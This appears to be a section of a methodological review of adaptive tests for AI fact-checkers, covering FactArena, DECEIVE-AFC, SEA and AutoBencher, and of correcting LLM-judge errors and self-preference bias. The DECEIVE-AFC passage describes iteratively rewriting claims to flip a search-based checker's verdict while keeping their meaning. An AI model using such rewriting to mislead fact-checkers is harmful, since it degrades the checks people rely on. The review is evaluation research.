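### FactArena's evolved claims

Half of FactArena's 400 original claims came from HOVER and half from FEVEROUS, two datasets of complex claims based on Wikipedia. The tested model has to break each claim into parts, extract evidence using the top Google result, and then give a verdict with a justification.

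For each claim, Lin and colleagues sampled the responses of eight models, and no model answered more than 245 claims. The 85 easy claims are therefore those that all eight models sampled for that claim judged correctly, and some of the other models might have got them wrong.

An easy way to measure how much of the fall from 100% to 68% is a selection effect would be to give the 85 original claims to the eight models that hadn't answered them. If those models scored 80%, say, the reversal would account for only 12 of the 32 points.

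The reversal prompt also included instructions to avoid plain negation and to try to make the claim harder to verify. o4-mini didn't always follow them. Its reversed claim about Kasper Schmeichel's father contains "never", one of the words it was supposed to avoid.

Part of the fall may also come from the models' instructions, which were to treat a claim as incorrect if any part of it was contradicted or unsupported. This makes true claims harder to judge correctly than false ones, because a model can reject a true claim when the evidence is incomplete. In one published example, a model rejected a claim that Denton is an industrial town in Greater Manchester, partly because the search result didn't mention industry. When o4-mini reverses a false claim, it produces a true one, which models can then reject for lack of evidence. If most of the 85 claims started out false, this could explain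 much of the drop. Splitting the 68% by original label would show whether it does.

For the later rewrites, o4-mini received the claim, two models' answers and a judge's comparison of them. It had to list the models' weaknesses and write a harder version that was logically equivalent or faithful to the original. But the prompt didn't include the correct verdict, and FactArena has no separate step for checking that the verdict still applies to the new version. This helps explain how the Schmeichel claim could become true again but keep the label "Refutes".

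Another published example starts with the false claim that the Battle of Antietam, fought in the American Civil War, came after American forces landed at Agat beach in the Second World War. By the second rewrite, the claim has become that people often wrongly believe this, even though the battle took place in the nineteenth century and the landing in the twentieth. A model could reasonably label the new claim true because the chronology is right, or false because there's no evidence that anyone holds this belief. Neither label would show an error about when the battle happened.

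In a third example, a claim about a 1999 heist film ends with an instruction to verify a connection between an actor and an audiobook narrator. An instruction is neither true nor false. Models may well do worse on claims like these, but that isn't good evidence that they are bad at fact-checking.

### How the ranking shifts

FactArena's ratings work as they do in chess: if one model's rating is d points above another's, its predicted chance of winning a comparison is

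1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

OpenAI's o3 came first with a rating of 1320, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 1128 and o4-mini with 1108. The 192-point gap between the first two means o3 should win about 75% of their comparisons. The judges assess the whole checking process, so this ranking differs from one based on correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy but came fourth, and Llama 4 Maverick was fifth on accuracy but twelfth in the ranking.

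After the claims were rewritten, the ratings of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen3 models rose noticeably. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that these models are more robust, and suggest that models whose ratings fell may have benefited from leaked test data. But the ratings average 1,000 across the 16 models, so when some rise, others must fall. A model's rating can therefore rise even if it makes more mistakes than before, as long as the other models worsen by more.

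All four of those models belong to a family that supplied one of the judges. This could easily be a coincidence, since the same is true of 11 of the 16 models. The judges' joint vote matched human annotators on 75% of a sample. It would still be worth checking whether the ratings rise as much with judges from other families.

The role of o4-mini is more awkward because it writes the evolved claims, is one of the 16 tested models, and is one of the judges whose comments guide the next rewrite. It may tend to write claims that it can judge correctly, or to target weaknesses that it detects in other models but doesn't share. There's no clear sign that it benefited, as it isn't among the four models singled out for their gains. But the researchers could have avoided the question by having a model outside the 16 write the claims.

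### Rewriting claims for checkers that search

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, test checkers that search the web, and they're much more careful about preserving meaning. They have GPT-4o rewrite real claims over several rounds, with feedback from a stand-in checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search. During this process, a rewrite succeeds only if it meets four conditions:

- The stand-in gives the wrong verdict.
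- An automatic measure finds the two versions similar in meaning.
- A language-inference model finds that each version implies the other.
- The stand-in's justification is still relevant to the claim.

The third condition is the two-way test that the vaguer euro claim would fail. For the final results, the researchers relax this test and require only that the two versions not contradict each other. The vaguer euro claim would then pass, because "between 1999 and 2003" doesn't contradict "in 2001". People therefore review any rewrite that misses the stricter thresholds to confirm that it keeps the original's factual content, and the reliability of the final results depends heavily on how carefully they do this.

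One experiment compared rewriting with and without the check on meaning. With the check, 42.1% of the rewrites flipped the stand-in's verdict, and 36.6% both flipped it and passed the final validity test. Without it, 43.3% flipped the verdict, but only 23.1% also passed. Nearly half of the apparent failures were therefore invalid without the check, compared with about an eighth with it. FactArena's rewrites had no comparable check, which is a good reason to distrust the lower accuracy in its later rounds.

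Ou and colleagues then gave the rewrites to three checkers that hadn't been used to produce them. The rewrites were based on 1,642 real-world claims from the MOCHEG benchmark.

| Checker | Accuracy on original claims (%) | Accuracy on rewrites (%) | Fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-in | 90.5 | 57.4 | 33.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 15.6 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |

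The rewrites lowered the stand-in's score most, as expected from Nie and colleagues' results, but every other checker also lost at least 15 points, so the rewrites clearly exploit weaknesses in more than one model. They also changed the ranking, with HiSS replacing DEFAME as the best of the three. Simpler edits, such as misspelling words or swapping characters, were less effective against all three.

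It's less clear how much of the fall in accuracy reflects poor judgement. Ou and colleagues note that the stand-in can often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict, so the starting accuracy of 90.5% overstates how well it checks claims itself. When a claim is reworded, the search may miss that article, and the model then has to check the claim itself. A useful control would be to measure accuracy on the original claims reworded plainly, with no attempt to mislead.

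## Searching a knowledge base near known errors

In a third kind of adaptive test, the tester chooses which facts to ask about but doesn't change them. If a model names the wrong venue for an art exhibition, the tester might ask about other exhibitions next. A language model still has to write the questions, but the answers come from an existing source such as Wikipedia, whereas in FACT-AUDIT GPT-4o writes both from memory. This search works better than random selection only if a model that gets one fact wrong is more likely to get similar facts wrong.

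### Evidence that errors cluster

To test whether a model's errors cluster, researchers have used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) turned each link into a statement for a model to call true or false, then averaged the results for each entity. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) used such scores to calculate homophily, which is 1 minus the average gap between an entity's score and its neighbours' scores. If an entity scores 0.8 and its two neighbours score 0.7 and 0.5, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so homophily is 0.8. In tests on five knowledge graphs, neighbours had more similar scores than entities picked at random. The random comparison is needed because a model that got nearly everything right would have high homophily even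 if its errors didn't cluster.

Errors in ordinary use also vary by topic. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sorted real conversations into 21 topics and found hallucination rates of 60% for dates and calendars, 36% for medical questions and 0% for three topics, including philosophy and legal concepts. Chance would explain part of the spread if some topics had only a few conversations.

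A model's error rate can depend on the kind of fact as well as the topic. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o on four kinds and found that it made the most errors on dates and on relations between entities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that errors often arise on arbitrary facts, where the training data have no pattern to learn. The venue of a small exhibition is surely one of these. A model could get hundreds of such venues wrong without a shared misconception, so a cluster of errors may not have a common cause that developers could fix.

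### How SEA searches Wikipedia

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a search built on this premise, called stochastic error ascent (SEA). It covers 7.1 million Wikipedia documents with 28.8 million paragraphs and is designed to reach the highest possible error rate on a fixed budget.

1. SEA picks a random first batch of 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
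2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions per paragraph, and the tested model answers them without seeing the paragraph.
3. Any paragraph with an error rate above 0.5 becomes a "source error".
4. SEA retrieves the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, then picks 40 at random from everything it retrieved. These go back to step 2.

To measure similarity, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SEA first compares source errors with the documents' abstracts, then only with paragraphs in the closest documents. This is much faster than comparing them with all 28.8 million paragraphs.

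Song and colleagues report a total of 20,000 questions, which matches 20 rounds of 40 × 25 = 1,000 questions. They also have GPT-4o reword each question several times, so the 25 questions per paragraph apparently include the rewordings. A paragraph's error rate may therefore be based on far fewer than 25 separate facts.

SEA also keeps a graph with an arrow from each source error to the similar source errors found in the next round. The program averages the error rates of all the paragraphs that a source led to, directly or through others, and drops the source from the search if the average is below 0.5. Read literally, this rule would never drop a source that had led to another, because every paragraph in the graph has an error rate above 0.5, so the average must also be above 0.5. Dropping sources did change the results, so the program presumably also counts retrieved paragraphs that the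 model handled well, or drops sources that led to no others.

### Replacing the questions with claims

SEA's multiple-choice questions test knowledge needed for fact-checking, but answering them is a different task. The model can compare four options and rely on one being right, whereas a fact-checker gets a single claim that may be false.

Changing the format would also upset the threshold. Suppose the model knows a share k of the facts in a paragraph and guesses at the rest. Its expected error rate is

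- 0.75 × (1 − k) with four options
- 0.5 × (1 − k) with true-or-false claims.

With four options, the expected error rate is above 0.5 when the model knows less than a third of the facts. With true-or-false claims, it can't exceed 0.5 even when the model knows nothing, so a paragraph would cross that threshold only through unlucky guesses or because the model held false beliefs. The equivalent threshold for true-or-false claims would be about 0.33. The tester would also need more claims per paragraph, because the model would guess correctly more often on facts it didn't know.

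In *KGLens*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how question format affects models' results on facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. One version of the test had only yes-or-no questions, and in the other about half the questions were open. GPT-4 was right more often than wrong on 84.79% of the facts about countries in the yes-or-no version and 74.06% in the mixed one. The much weaker Babbage-002 scored 57.46% and 34.39%, but guessing alone would give 50% and 25%.

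A tester using claims would also need false claims. Zheng and colleagues make them by replacing the answer with another of the same type, after checking that Wikidata doesn't list the replacement as correct. They also found that a model's verdict can depend on the wording. One model correctly said that people in Tonga drive on the left, but answered no when asked whether the left was the driving side in Tonga. SEA would need to test each fact in both true and false forms to catch this.

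### Searching over topics with AutoBencher

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), SEA's closest competitor, chooses topics rather than paragraphs. It has GPT-4 Turbo propose topics, such as Fordism (the system of mass production), and write questions on them from Wikipedia articles. The tested model answers without seeing the articles. *AutoBencher* then gives GPT-4 Turbo the model's accuracy on each topic so far and asks for topics on which accuracy will be low. A run has eight rounds of five topics, with 50 questions per topic, and costs about $15.

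At the end, AutoBencher ranks the topics by testing 17 models on them and calculating

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from their results on older benchmarks. A topic qualifies only if it's salient, which for factual subjects means its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

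AutoBencher may choose a topic with fewer errors if the models' scores on it vary more. In an invented example, three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on topic A, and all score 50% on topic B. Topic A has a difficulty of 0.1 and a separability of 0.133, which add 0.1 + 1.33 = 1.43 to J. Topic B adds only 0.5. If the topics are equally novel, AutoBencher would choose A, even though the models fail on an average of 30% of its questions, compared with 50% of B's.

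Li and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4 Turbo proposed difficult topics without seeing any earlier results. The table compares the difficulty of the resulting questions with that of subjects from MMLU, a standard human-written benchmark.

| Subject | MMLU | AutoBencher without earlier results | Full AutoBencher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
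| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 |

The language model wrote harder questions in all three subjects when it could see the earlier results. This comparison is close to the control that FACT-AUDIT lacks, and is good evidence that a language model can learn from another model's scores where to look for errors. The science row contradicts the paper's claim that the version without earlier results still beats the human-written questions on every measure.

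The articles matter at least as much as the adaptation. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without the articles, difficulty fell to zero, and the median model answered 95% of them correctly.

AutoBencher also found topics that change the ranking of models. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average across the economics benchmarks but 16th on Fordism, while the small OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Questions that people wrote on AutoBencher's topics were still harder than the existing human-written benchmarks, so the extra difficulty seems to come from the topics and not from quirks in GPT-4 Turbo's writing.

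### SEA against AutoBencher

Song and colleagues compared SEA and AutoBencher on 2,000 questions each. The average error rate across the tested models was 0.38 for SEA and 0.30 for AutoBencher, so SEA found 26.7% more errors, the figure reported in their abstract. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V3, whose error rate was 0.42 with SEA and 0.26 with AutoBencher.

SEA had some advantages over AutoBencher besides its search method. It ran a separate search for each model, while every model answered the same AutoBencher questions. SEA also doesn't require its topics to be well known. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong include the year in which James B. Stump received his doctorate and the art space that showed Clare Kenny's "If I was a Rich Girl" in 2019. If the researchers kept AutoBencher's 500,000-view rule, some of the difference is because SEA's questions covered more obscure topics. AutoBencher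 was also designed to accept fewer errors in exchange for novelty and separability, so its error rate understates how well it works.

### Counting tasks against paragraphs

The other comparison, in which SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, is much less informative. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another without any knowledge base. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, writes a new type of task as a short program, and discards it if it's too similar to one already in the archive. The tested model then tries the task several times. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each.

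Most of these tasks don't test facts. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", but it failed to replace "dog".

For this comparison, Song and colleagues counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and source errors for SEA. A failed task is a type of problem the model can't do, while a source error is a single paragraph on which it missed more than half the questions. If a model fails on a paragraph about one exhibition, SEA also looks for paragraphs about other exhibitions, whereas Automated Capability Discovery would reject another exhibition task as a near-duplicate. SEA was therefore almost certain to have the higher count. A fairer comparison would group SEA's source errors using the same novelty test and count the groups.

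The stated costs are also puzzling. SEA's cost per error was supposedly 599 times lower than Automated Capability Discovery's on the same budget, but if both methods had spent the same amount, it would be 40.7 times lower. Automated Capability Discovery seems to have cost roughly 15 times as much in dollars, unless the two figures average over models differently.

### SEA against random selection

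The best evidence for SEA comes from its ablation, in which Song and colleagues removed parts of the method and reran it on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When SEA picked paragraphs at random in every round, with GPT-4o still writing the questions, the cumulative error rate barely rose. With the search, it climbed over the 20 rounds. A version with the search but no pruning roughly matched the full method for a few rounds, then had a lower error rate. So the extra errors came from how SEA chose paragraphs, not just from GPT-4o's skill at writing hard questions.

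But this doesn't show that the errors are varied. The paper prints five of GPT-4o's errors in full, and four of them are about artworks or exhibitions. A developer could learn about as much from ten questions like these as from a thousand.

Similarity also doesn't predict errors very well. The researchers trained a small language model to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would fail on it, using 4,402 paragraphs from a longer search. The better of two versions was right 67.85% of the time. SEA had already chosen these paragraphs for their similarity to earlier failures, which made the task harder.

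Another experiment raises doubts about the errors. The researchers took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked them again with the relevant facts supplied. It got only 28.6% right. They conclude that GPT-4o keeps relying on what it learned in training. But random guessing would get 25%, and in FACT-AUDIT the same model gave the wrong verdict on less than 2% of claims that came with evidence. Faulty retrieval or wrong answer keys would explain the result just as well, although the researchers' human check found no errors in the answer keys. Someone should read a sample of the 714 remaining failures to look for the cause.

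SEA is cheap to run. For GPT-4o, writing 20,000 questions cost $32.90 and answering them cost $7.91, or about 0.2 cents per question in total. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, cost $48.36 for the answers alone. FACT-AUDIT costs over ten times as much per claim, but it also grades the model's justification, which a multiple-choice test can't do.

### Giving each model the others' questions

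Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models, then tested all but DeepSeek-R1, which they left out because of its cost, on the questions found for the other models. The same test would show whether FACT-AUDIT's loop finds weaknesses particular to one model.

The results suggest that many of SEA's questions are hard for models in general. DeepSeek-V3's set was difficult for most models, the sets found for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were easier, and o1-mini did badly on all of them. (The researchers write in the caption to these results that higher accuracy means harder questions, which must be a slip.) They don't report whether each model did worse on its own set than its performance on the other sets would predict, a comparison needed to separate general difficulty from a model's own weaknesses.

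When GPT-4o mini answered GPT-4o's questions, its results had a correlation of 0.917 with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o answered GPT-4o mini's questions, the correlation was only 0.423, about the same as between models from different companies. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini learned to imitate GPT-4o. That's possible, but the two question sets cover different subjects, which could also produce the asymmetry.

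Lu and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on the 1,330 tasks from the GPT-4o search. It did much worse than GPT-4o, especially on tasks with several steps of reasoning. They then ran a new search aimed at Llama3-8B, which produced 1,395 tasks, including a logic puzzle that sent the model into an endless loop. Reusing tasks allows a direct comparison between models, while a new search is better at finding what a particular model gets wrong.

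### Errors that a search can miss

SEA can only find errors that connect, through a chain of similar paragraphs, to something in its first batch. Suppose a model has a weakness that affects 1% of paragraphs. The chance that 40 paragraphs drawn independently at random include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Two times out of three, SEA's first batch of random paragraphs would contain no example of this weakness, and SEA might never find it because it draws no new random paragraphs after that. The problem gets worse as models improve, because if the model does well on all 40 paragraphs, the search has no errors to start from.

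The starting batch affected which errors SEA found. When SEA began with paragraphs from the 13 categories, GPT-4o mini had a distinct group of errors on topics including history and society. When SEA began with paragraphs from anywhere in Wikipedia, the model's errors were mainly about baseball and transport projects. Running SEA from several starting batches, or drawing a few paragraphs at random in each round, would reduce this dependence.

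KGLens handles the problem by keeping a probability distribution for how likely the model is to fail on each fact, based on past answers about that fact and its neighbours. Before each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution and asks about the facts with the highest values, a method known as Thompson sampling. An untested fact has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high value even if it's far from any known error.

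On a graph of about 2,700 basketball facts, a method that shares results between neighbouring facts found the hardest ones as accurately as four and a half passes through the whole graph, with 65% of the computation. Zheng and colleagues warn that sharing helps less when the graph is fragmented. The method also keeps a distribution for every fact, which would be harder with 28.8 million paragraphs. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) avoids this problem by testing topics instead of individual facts, and uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the most informative topics to test next.

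AutoBencher can jump to a distant topic, but only if GPT-4 Turbo proposes it. With more randomness in the proposals, it settled on trade disputes over rare-earth elements, which were about as difficult as its earlier choice in economics. A single run therefore doesn't find every weak spot. The 500,000-view rule also excludes most obscure subjects. Automated Capability Discovery isn't limited by a knowledge base, and it hadn't run out of tasks after 5,000 attempts, when about 20% of its proposals were still new. Its results also depend on which model invents the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, it found 2,873 distinct tasks for GPT-4o instead of 1,330.

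A search can only test a model on facts in its source. Wikipedia has little on a rumour that began this morning, and it doesn't pair headlines with their stories, so it has no examples of misleading headlines to test. In the invented newsroom, such headlines cause nearly half of the model's failures, and SEA would miss them however long it searched Wikipedia. The newsroom would need to give SEA a different knowledge base, such as an archive of stories with their headlines.

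## Wrong reference answers, unfair claims and fallible judges

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and an adaptive test then looks for more claims like that one.

GPT-4o might get the unit conversion wrong in the invented, false claim about how far a cheetah runs in a second, and write a reference answer that accepts the claim. A tested model that correctly rejects the claim would then score 3 or less. FACT-AUDIT treats a low score as a sign that the claim is hard, so GPT-4o may write another claim that needs a conversion and get that wrong too. In SEA, wrong answer keys can push a paragraph over the error threshold and send the search towards similar paragraphs, where GPT-4o may misread the text in the same way. The search also moves towards claims with no clear answer, because any answer to them can get a bad mark.

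A few faults can spoil the results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims have wrong reference answers, and the model fails on 2% of the other 980, or about 20. Half of the apparent failures are then faults in the test. If a better model fails on 0.5% of those 980 claims, or about 5, the share rises to 80%. In real tests, about half of the apparent errors in *Adversarial NLI* and about half of the unchecked rewrites in *DECEIVE-AFC* didn't hold up.

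### Correcting the failure rate

The judge also makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed failure rate combines the failures it catches with its false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

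observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for it gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They define sensitivity in terms of correct answers instead of failures, but the formula has the same form. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent version for failure rates and adds the condition that the judge must flag true failures more often than acceptable answers.

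Suppose FACT-AUDIT's judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% (assumed values). GPT-4o's observed failure rate of 12.02% then corresponds to a true rate of

(0.1202 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.0202 / 0.8 ≈ 2.5%.

For Mistral-7B, the observed 54.79% corresponds to a true failure rate of 0.4479/0.8, or about 56%. So the same judge makes GPT-4o's failure rate look almost five times as high as it is but barely changes Mistral-7B's. On these assumptions, GPT-4o failed on about 25 of its 990 claims, and the judge detected 22 or 23 of those. The other 97 or so of the 119 reported failures were acceptable answers.

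The next table shows how the corrected rates depend on the assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity (%) | Assumed specificity (%) | GPT-4o's true rate (%) | Mistral-7B's true rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 99 | 12.4 | 60.4 |
| 90 | 95 | 8.3 | 58.6 |
| 90 | 90 | 2.5 | 56.0 |
| 80 | 90 | 2.9 | 64.0 |

For GPT-4o, the judge's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity, because a good model produces many acceptable answers that the judge could wrongly mark as failures and few failures that it could miss.

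FACT-AUDIT's results limit how low the specificity can be. Lin and colleagues report a failure rate of only 6.46% when GPT-4o checked fake news with evidence. A specificity of 90% would imply an impossible true failure rate of about −4%, so apart from sampling error, the specificity there must have been at least 93.5%. It could have been lower on other kinds of claim.

### When the correction breaks

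The correction works only if the judge is as accurate on the test's claims as on the claims used to measure its accuracy. An adaptive test is likely to violate this condition. Claims that are hard for the tested model are often hard for the judge too, and because the search looks for errors, it also favors claims where the judge marks a correct answer as wrong.

Suppose the judge scores 90% on both measures for ordinary claims, but on the hard claims that the search selects its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 75%. If the tested model truly fails on 20% of the hard claims, the observed rate is

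0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.36.

Correcting the raw 36% with the figures for ordinary claims gives (0.36 − 0.1)/0.8 = 32.5%, which is better but still much too high. The right figures give 0.11/0.55 = 20%.

Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the tested claims and the calibration set, the human-labelled answers used to measure the judge. They assume that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect answers are the same in both sets, which may not hold if the tested claims are harder.

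The judge's accuracy can also differ between tested models, which makes comparisons unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions whose answers were known. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from Mistral Large, the judge, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with one set of judge accuracy figures for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference. FACT-AUDIT uses one judge for all 13 models, so applying a single correction to its whole table could produce the same kind of error.

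Fiedler explains this mainly by the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that rejects good and bad answers equally often. The formula multiplies any mismatch in the judge's accuracy by 1/J. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula has no solution when J is 0, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case from its derivation.

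The formula also doesn't help when the judge reports no failures. If specificity is perfect, the corrected rate is the reported rate divided by the sensitivity, so a reported rate of zero stays zero however many failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that without independent human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

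Measuring a judge's error rates precisely takes many human labels, even when the judge is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 (87.1%) and its specificity was 91/94 (96.8%). The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that both figures stayed constant. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from roughly 1% to 9%. If FACT-AUDIT's judge had the same results, GPT-4o's true failure rate could be from about 4% to 13%, before counting uncertainty in the sensitivity.

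### What the human checks covered

People checked some of the material from all three systems, but no check measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the claims where the tested model supposedly failed.

For FACT-AUDIT, three professional fact-checkers assessed 600 items, 200 from each group of claims. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

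| Material | Acceptable (%) | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference answers | 90.33 | 0.762 |
| Grades and comments | 89.02 | 0.658 |
| Evidence | 87.00 | 0.619 |
| Social media threads | 81.83 | 0.581 |

These are respectable figures for text written by a language model, but the errors are common enough to matter. If 9.67% of the reference answers in GPT-4o's own test were unacceptable, that would be about 96 claims, compared with 119 reported failures. The two groups may hardly overlap, or the faulty reference answers may account for most of the failures. The fact-checkers' sample came from all the evaluations, so it can't show how large the overlap is. Having them check the 119 failures would have shown how many involved faulty reference answers.

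The 89.02% figure for grades mixes both kinds of error, so it isn't a sensitivity or a specificity either. If a model fails on 2.5% of claims, a judge that passes every answer is right 97.5% of the time but catches none of the failures. The fact-checkers also judged whether the existing grade and comment were acceptable, which is a more lenient test than grading the answer themselves without seeing either.

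FactArena checked its panel of four judges against five people on 100 comparisons between two models, and the panel agreed with the people on 75% of them. Agreement was 69% without the written guidelines and 66% when each judge used its own analysis as the reference. With 100 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of more than four points, so it is plausible but not certain that the guidelines help.

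One judge, o4-mini, agreed with the human annotators on 85% of the comparisons, more than the full panel did. The other judges agreed with the annotators on between 67% and 72%, so their votes seem to have lowered the panel's score. On average, the judges agreed with the panel's majority more than 92% of the time. This is partly because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, but it also suggests that the judges share many mistakes. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The human check also doesn't cover the labels of the evolved claims, which is where the error in the Schmeichel example occurred.

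SEA had the best result. Five college students checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions against the paragraphs they came from, and Song and colleagues report that every answer passed. The true rate of this kind of error is therefore probably below 0.3%, so such errors can explain hardly any of the failures SEA found.

But the check only tested whether the answer agreed with the source paragraph. If Wikipedia is wrong or out of date, so is the answer key, and the students would still have approved it. The students could also see the paragraph, while the tested model could not. A question such as "In which city did the exhibition open?" (an invented example) is easy to answer with the paragraph and impossible to answer without knowing which exhibition it means. A second group of students could have checked for such questions by reading them without the paragraph.

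### When GPT-4o grades itself

FACT-AUDIT can miss real failures as well as report false ones when it uses GPT-4o to test GPT-4o. If GPT-4o has learned something false, its reference answer may contain the same mistake as the answer being tested, and the judge will be comparing two answers that match. Other models would lose marks for answering correctly.

The judge may also prefer GPT-4o's style. This is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers high marks may have written good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality. One can also compare how the judge rates its own answers with how other judges rate them.

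Studies that took the second approach got mixed results. *UDA* (2025) found biases from −38% to +90% on one dataset, so some judges underrated their own answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, while a Qwen judge was 2.78% harsher on its own family. The exception is even clearer in Fiedler's biology results, where Gemma 4 31B, as judge, placed Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 11.5 points, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead.

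*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent bias in medical questions, where every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it apparently didn't depend on the names. The paper also suggests that better grading rubrics won't solve the problem. In FactArena, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to rank models from their own families higher without guidelines, and Lin and colleagues report that this bias diminished when the judges had guidelines.

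In FactArena, judges cannot assess their own answers, but DeepSeek-V3 can still judge DeepSeek-R1. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function like them, so excluding a judge's own answers may not be enough to prevent this bias.

A small bias in the judge could change FACT-AUDIT's ranking. GPT-4o's observed failure rate was only four points below Qwen2.5-72B's 16.00%. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 95% on GPT-4o's answers and 90% on Qwen's. The true failure rates would then be 8.3% for GPT-4o and 7.5% for Qwen, which would put Qwen first. GPT-4o's lead over Mistral-7B is far too large for a bias of this size to explain. Regrading the top few models' answers with judges and reference answers from other model families would show whether the order holds.

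### Failures that vanish on a second try

A model may fail on a claim once and get it right the next time. If a tester selects claims because the model failed on a single try, those claims will look harder than they are, and some of the failures will disappear when the tester asks again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. FactArena's 85 easy claims show the same effect in reverse, looking easier than they are.

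In a hypothetical test of 1,000 claims, the tester asks about each claim once, then asks again about every claim marked as a failure.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Chance of a failing mark | Failing marks, first try | Failing marks, both tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 880 | 5% | 44 | 2.2 |
| Hard | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong reference answer | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 114 | 47.2 |

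The model failed on 94 claims with correct reference answers the first time, and on only about 27 of those the second time. The first failures were real and belong in the overall failure rate. But the model's average failure probability on these claims is 29%, so it would be wrong to describe all 94 as claims it can't handle.

To correct for this, the tester can test the selected claims again and use only the new results to estimate how often the model fails on them. Including the first try would bring back the bias. If the tester tested each claim five more times and averaged all six tries, the estimate would be about 41% instead of 29%.

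Retesting doesn't remove failures caused by wrong reference answers. In the table, wrong reference answers cause 18% of the failing marks on the first try but 42% of those that remain after the second, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong every time. Someone still has to check the reference answers for the remaining failures, though there are fewer to check.

Asking the same question again may not reveal much. Lin and colleagues set the tested models' randomness to zero in both FACT-AUDIT and FactArena, so a model will often repeat its answer word for word. It would be more useful to reword the claim without changing its meaning, write a new reference answer and grade the new response.

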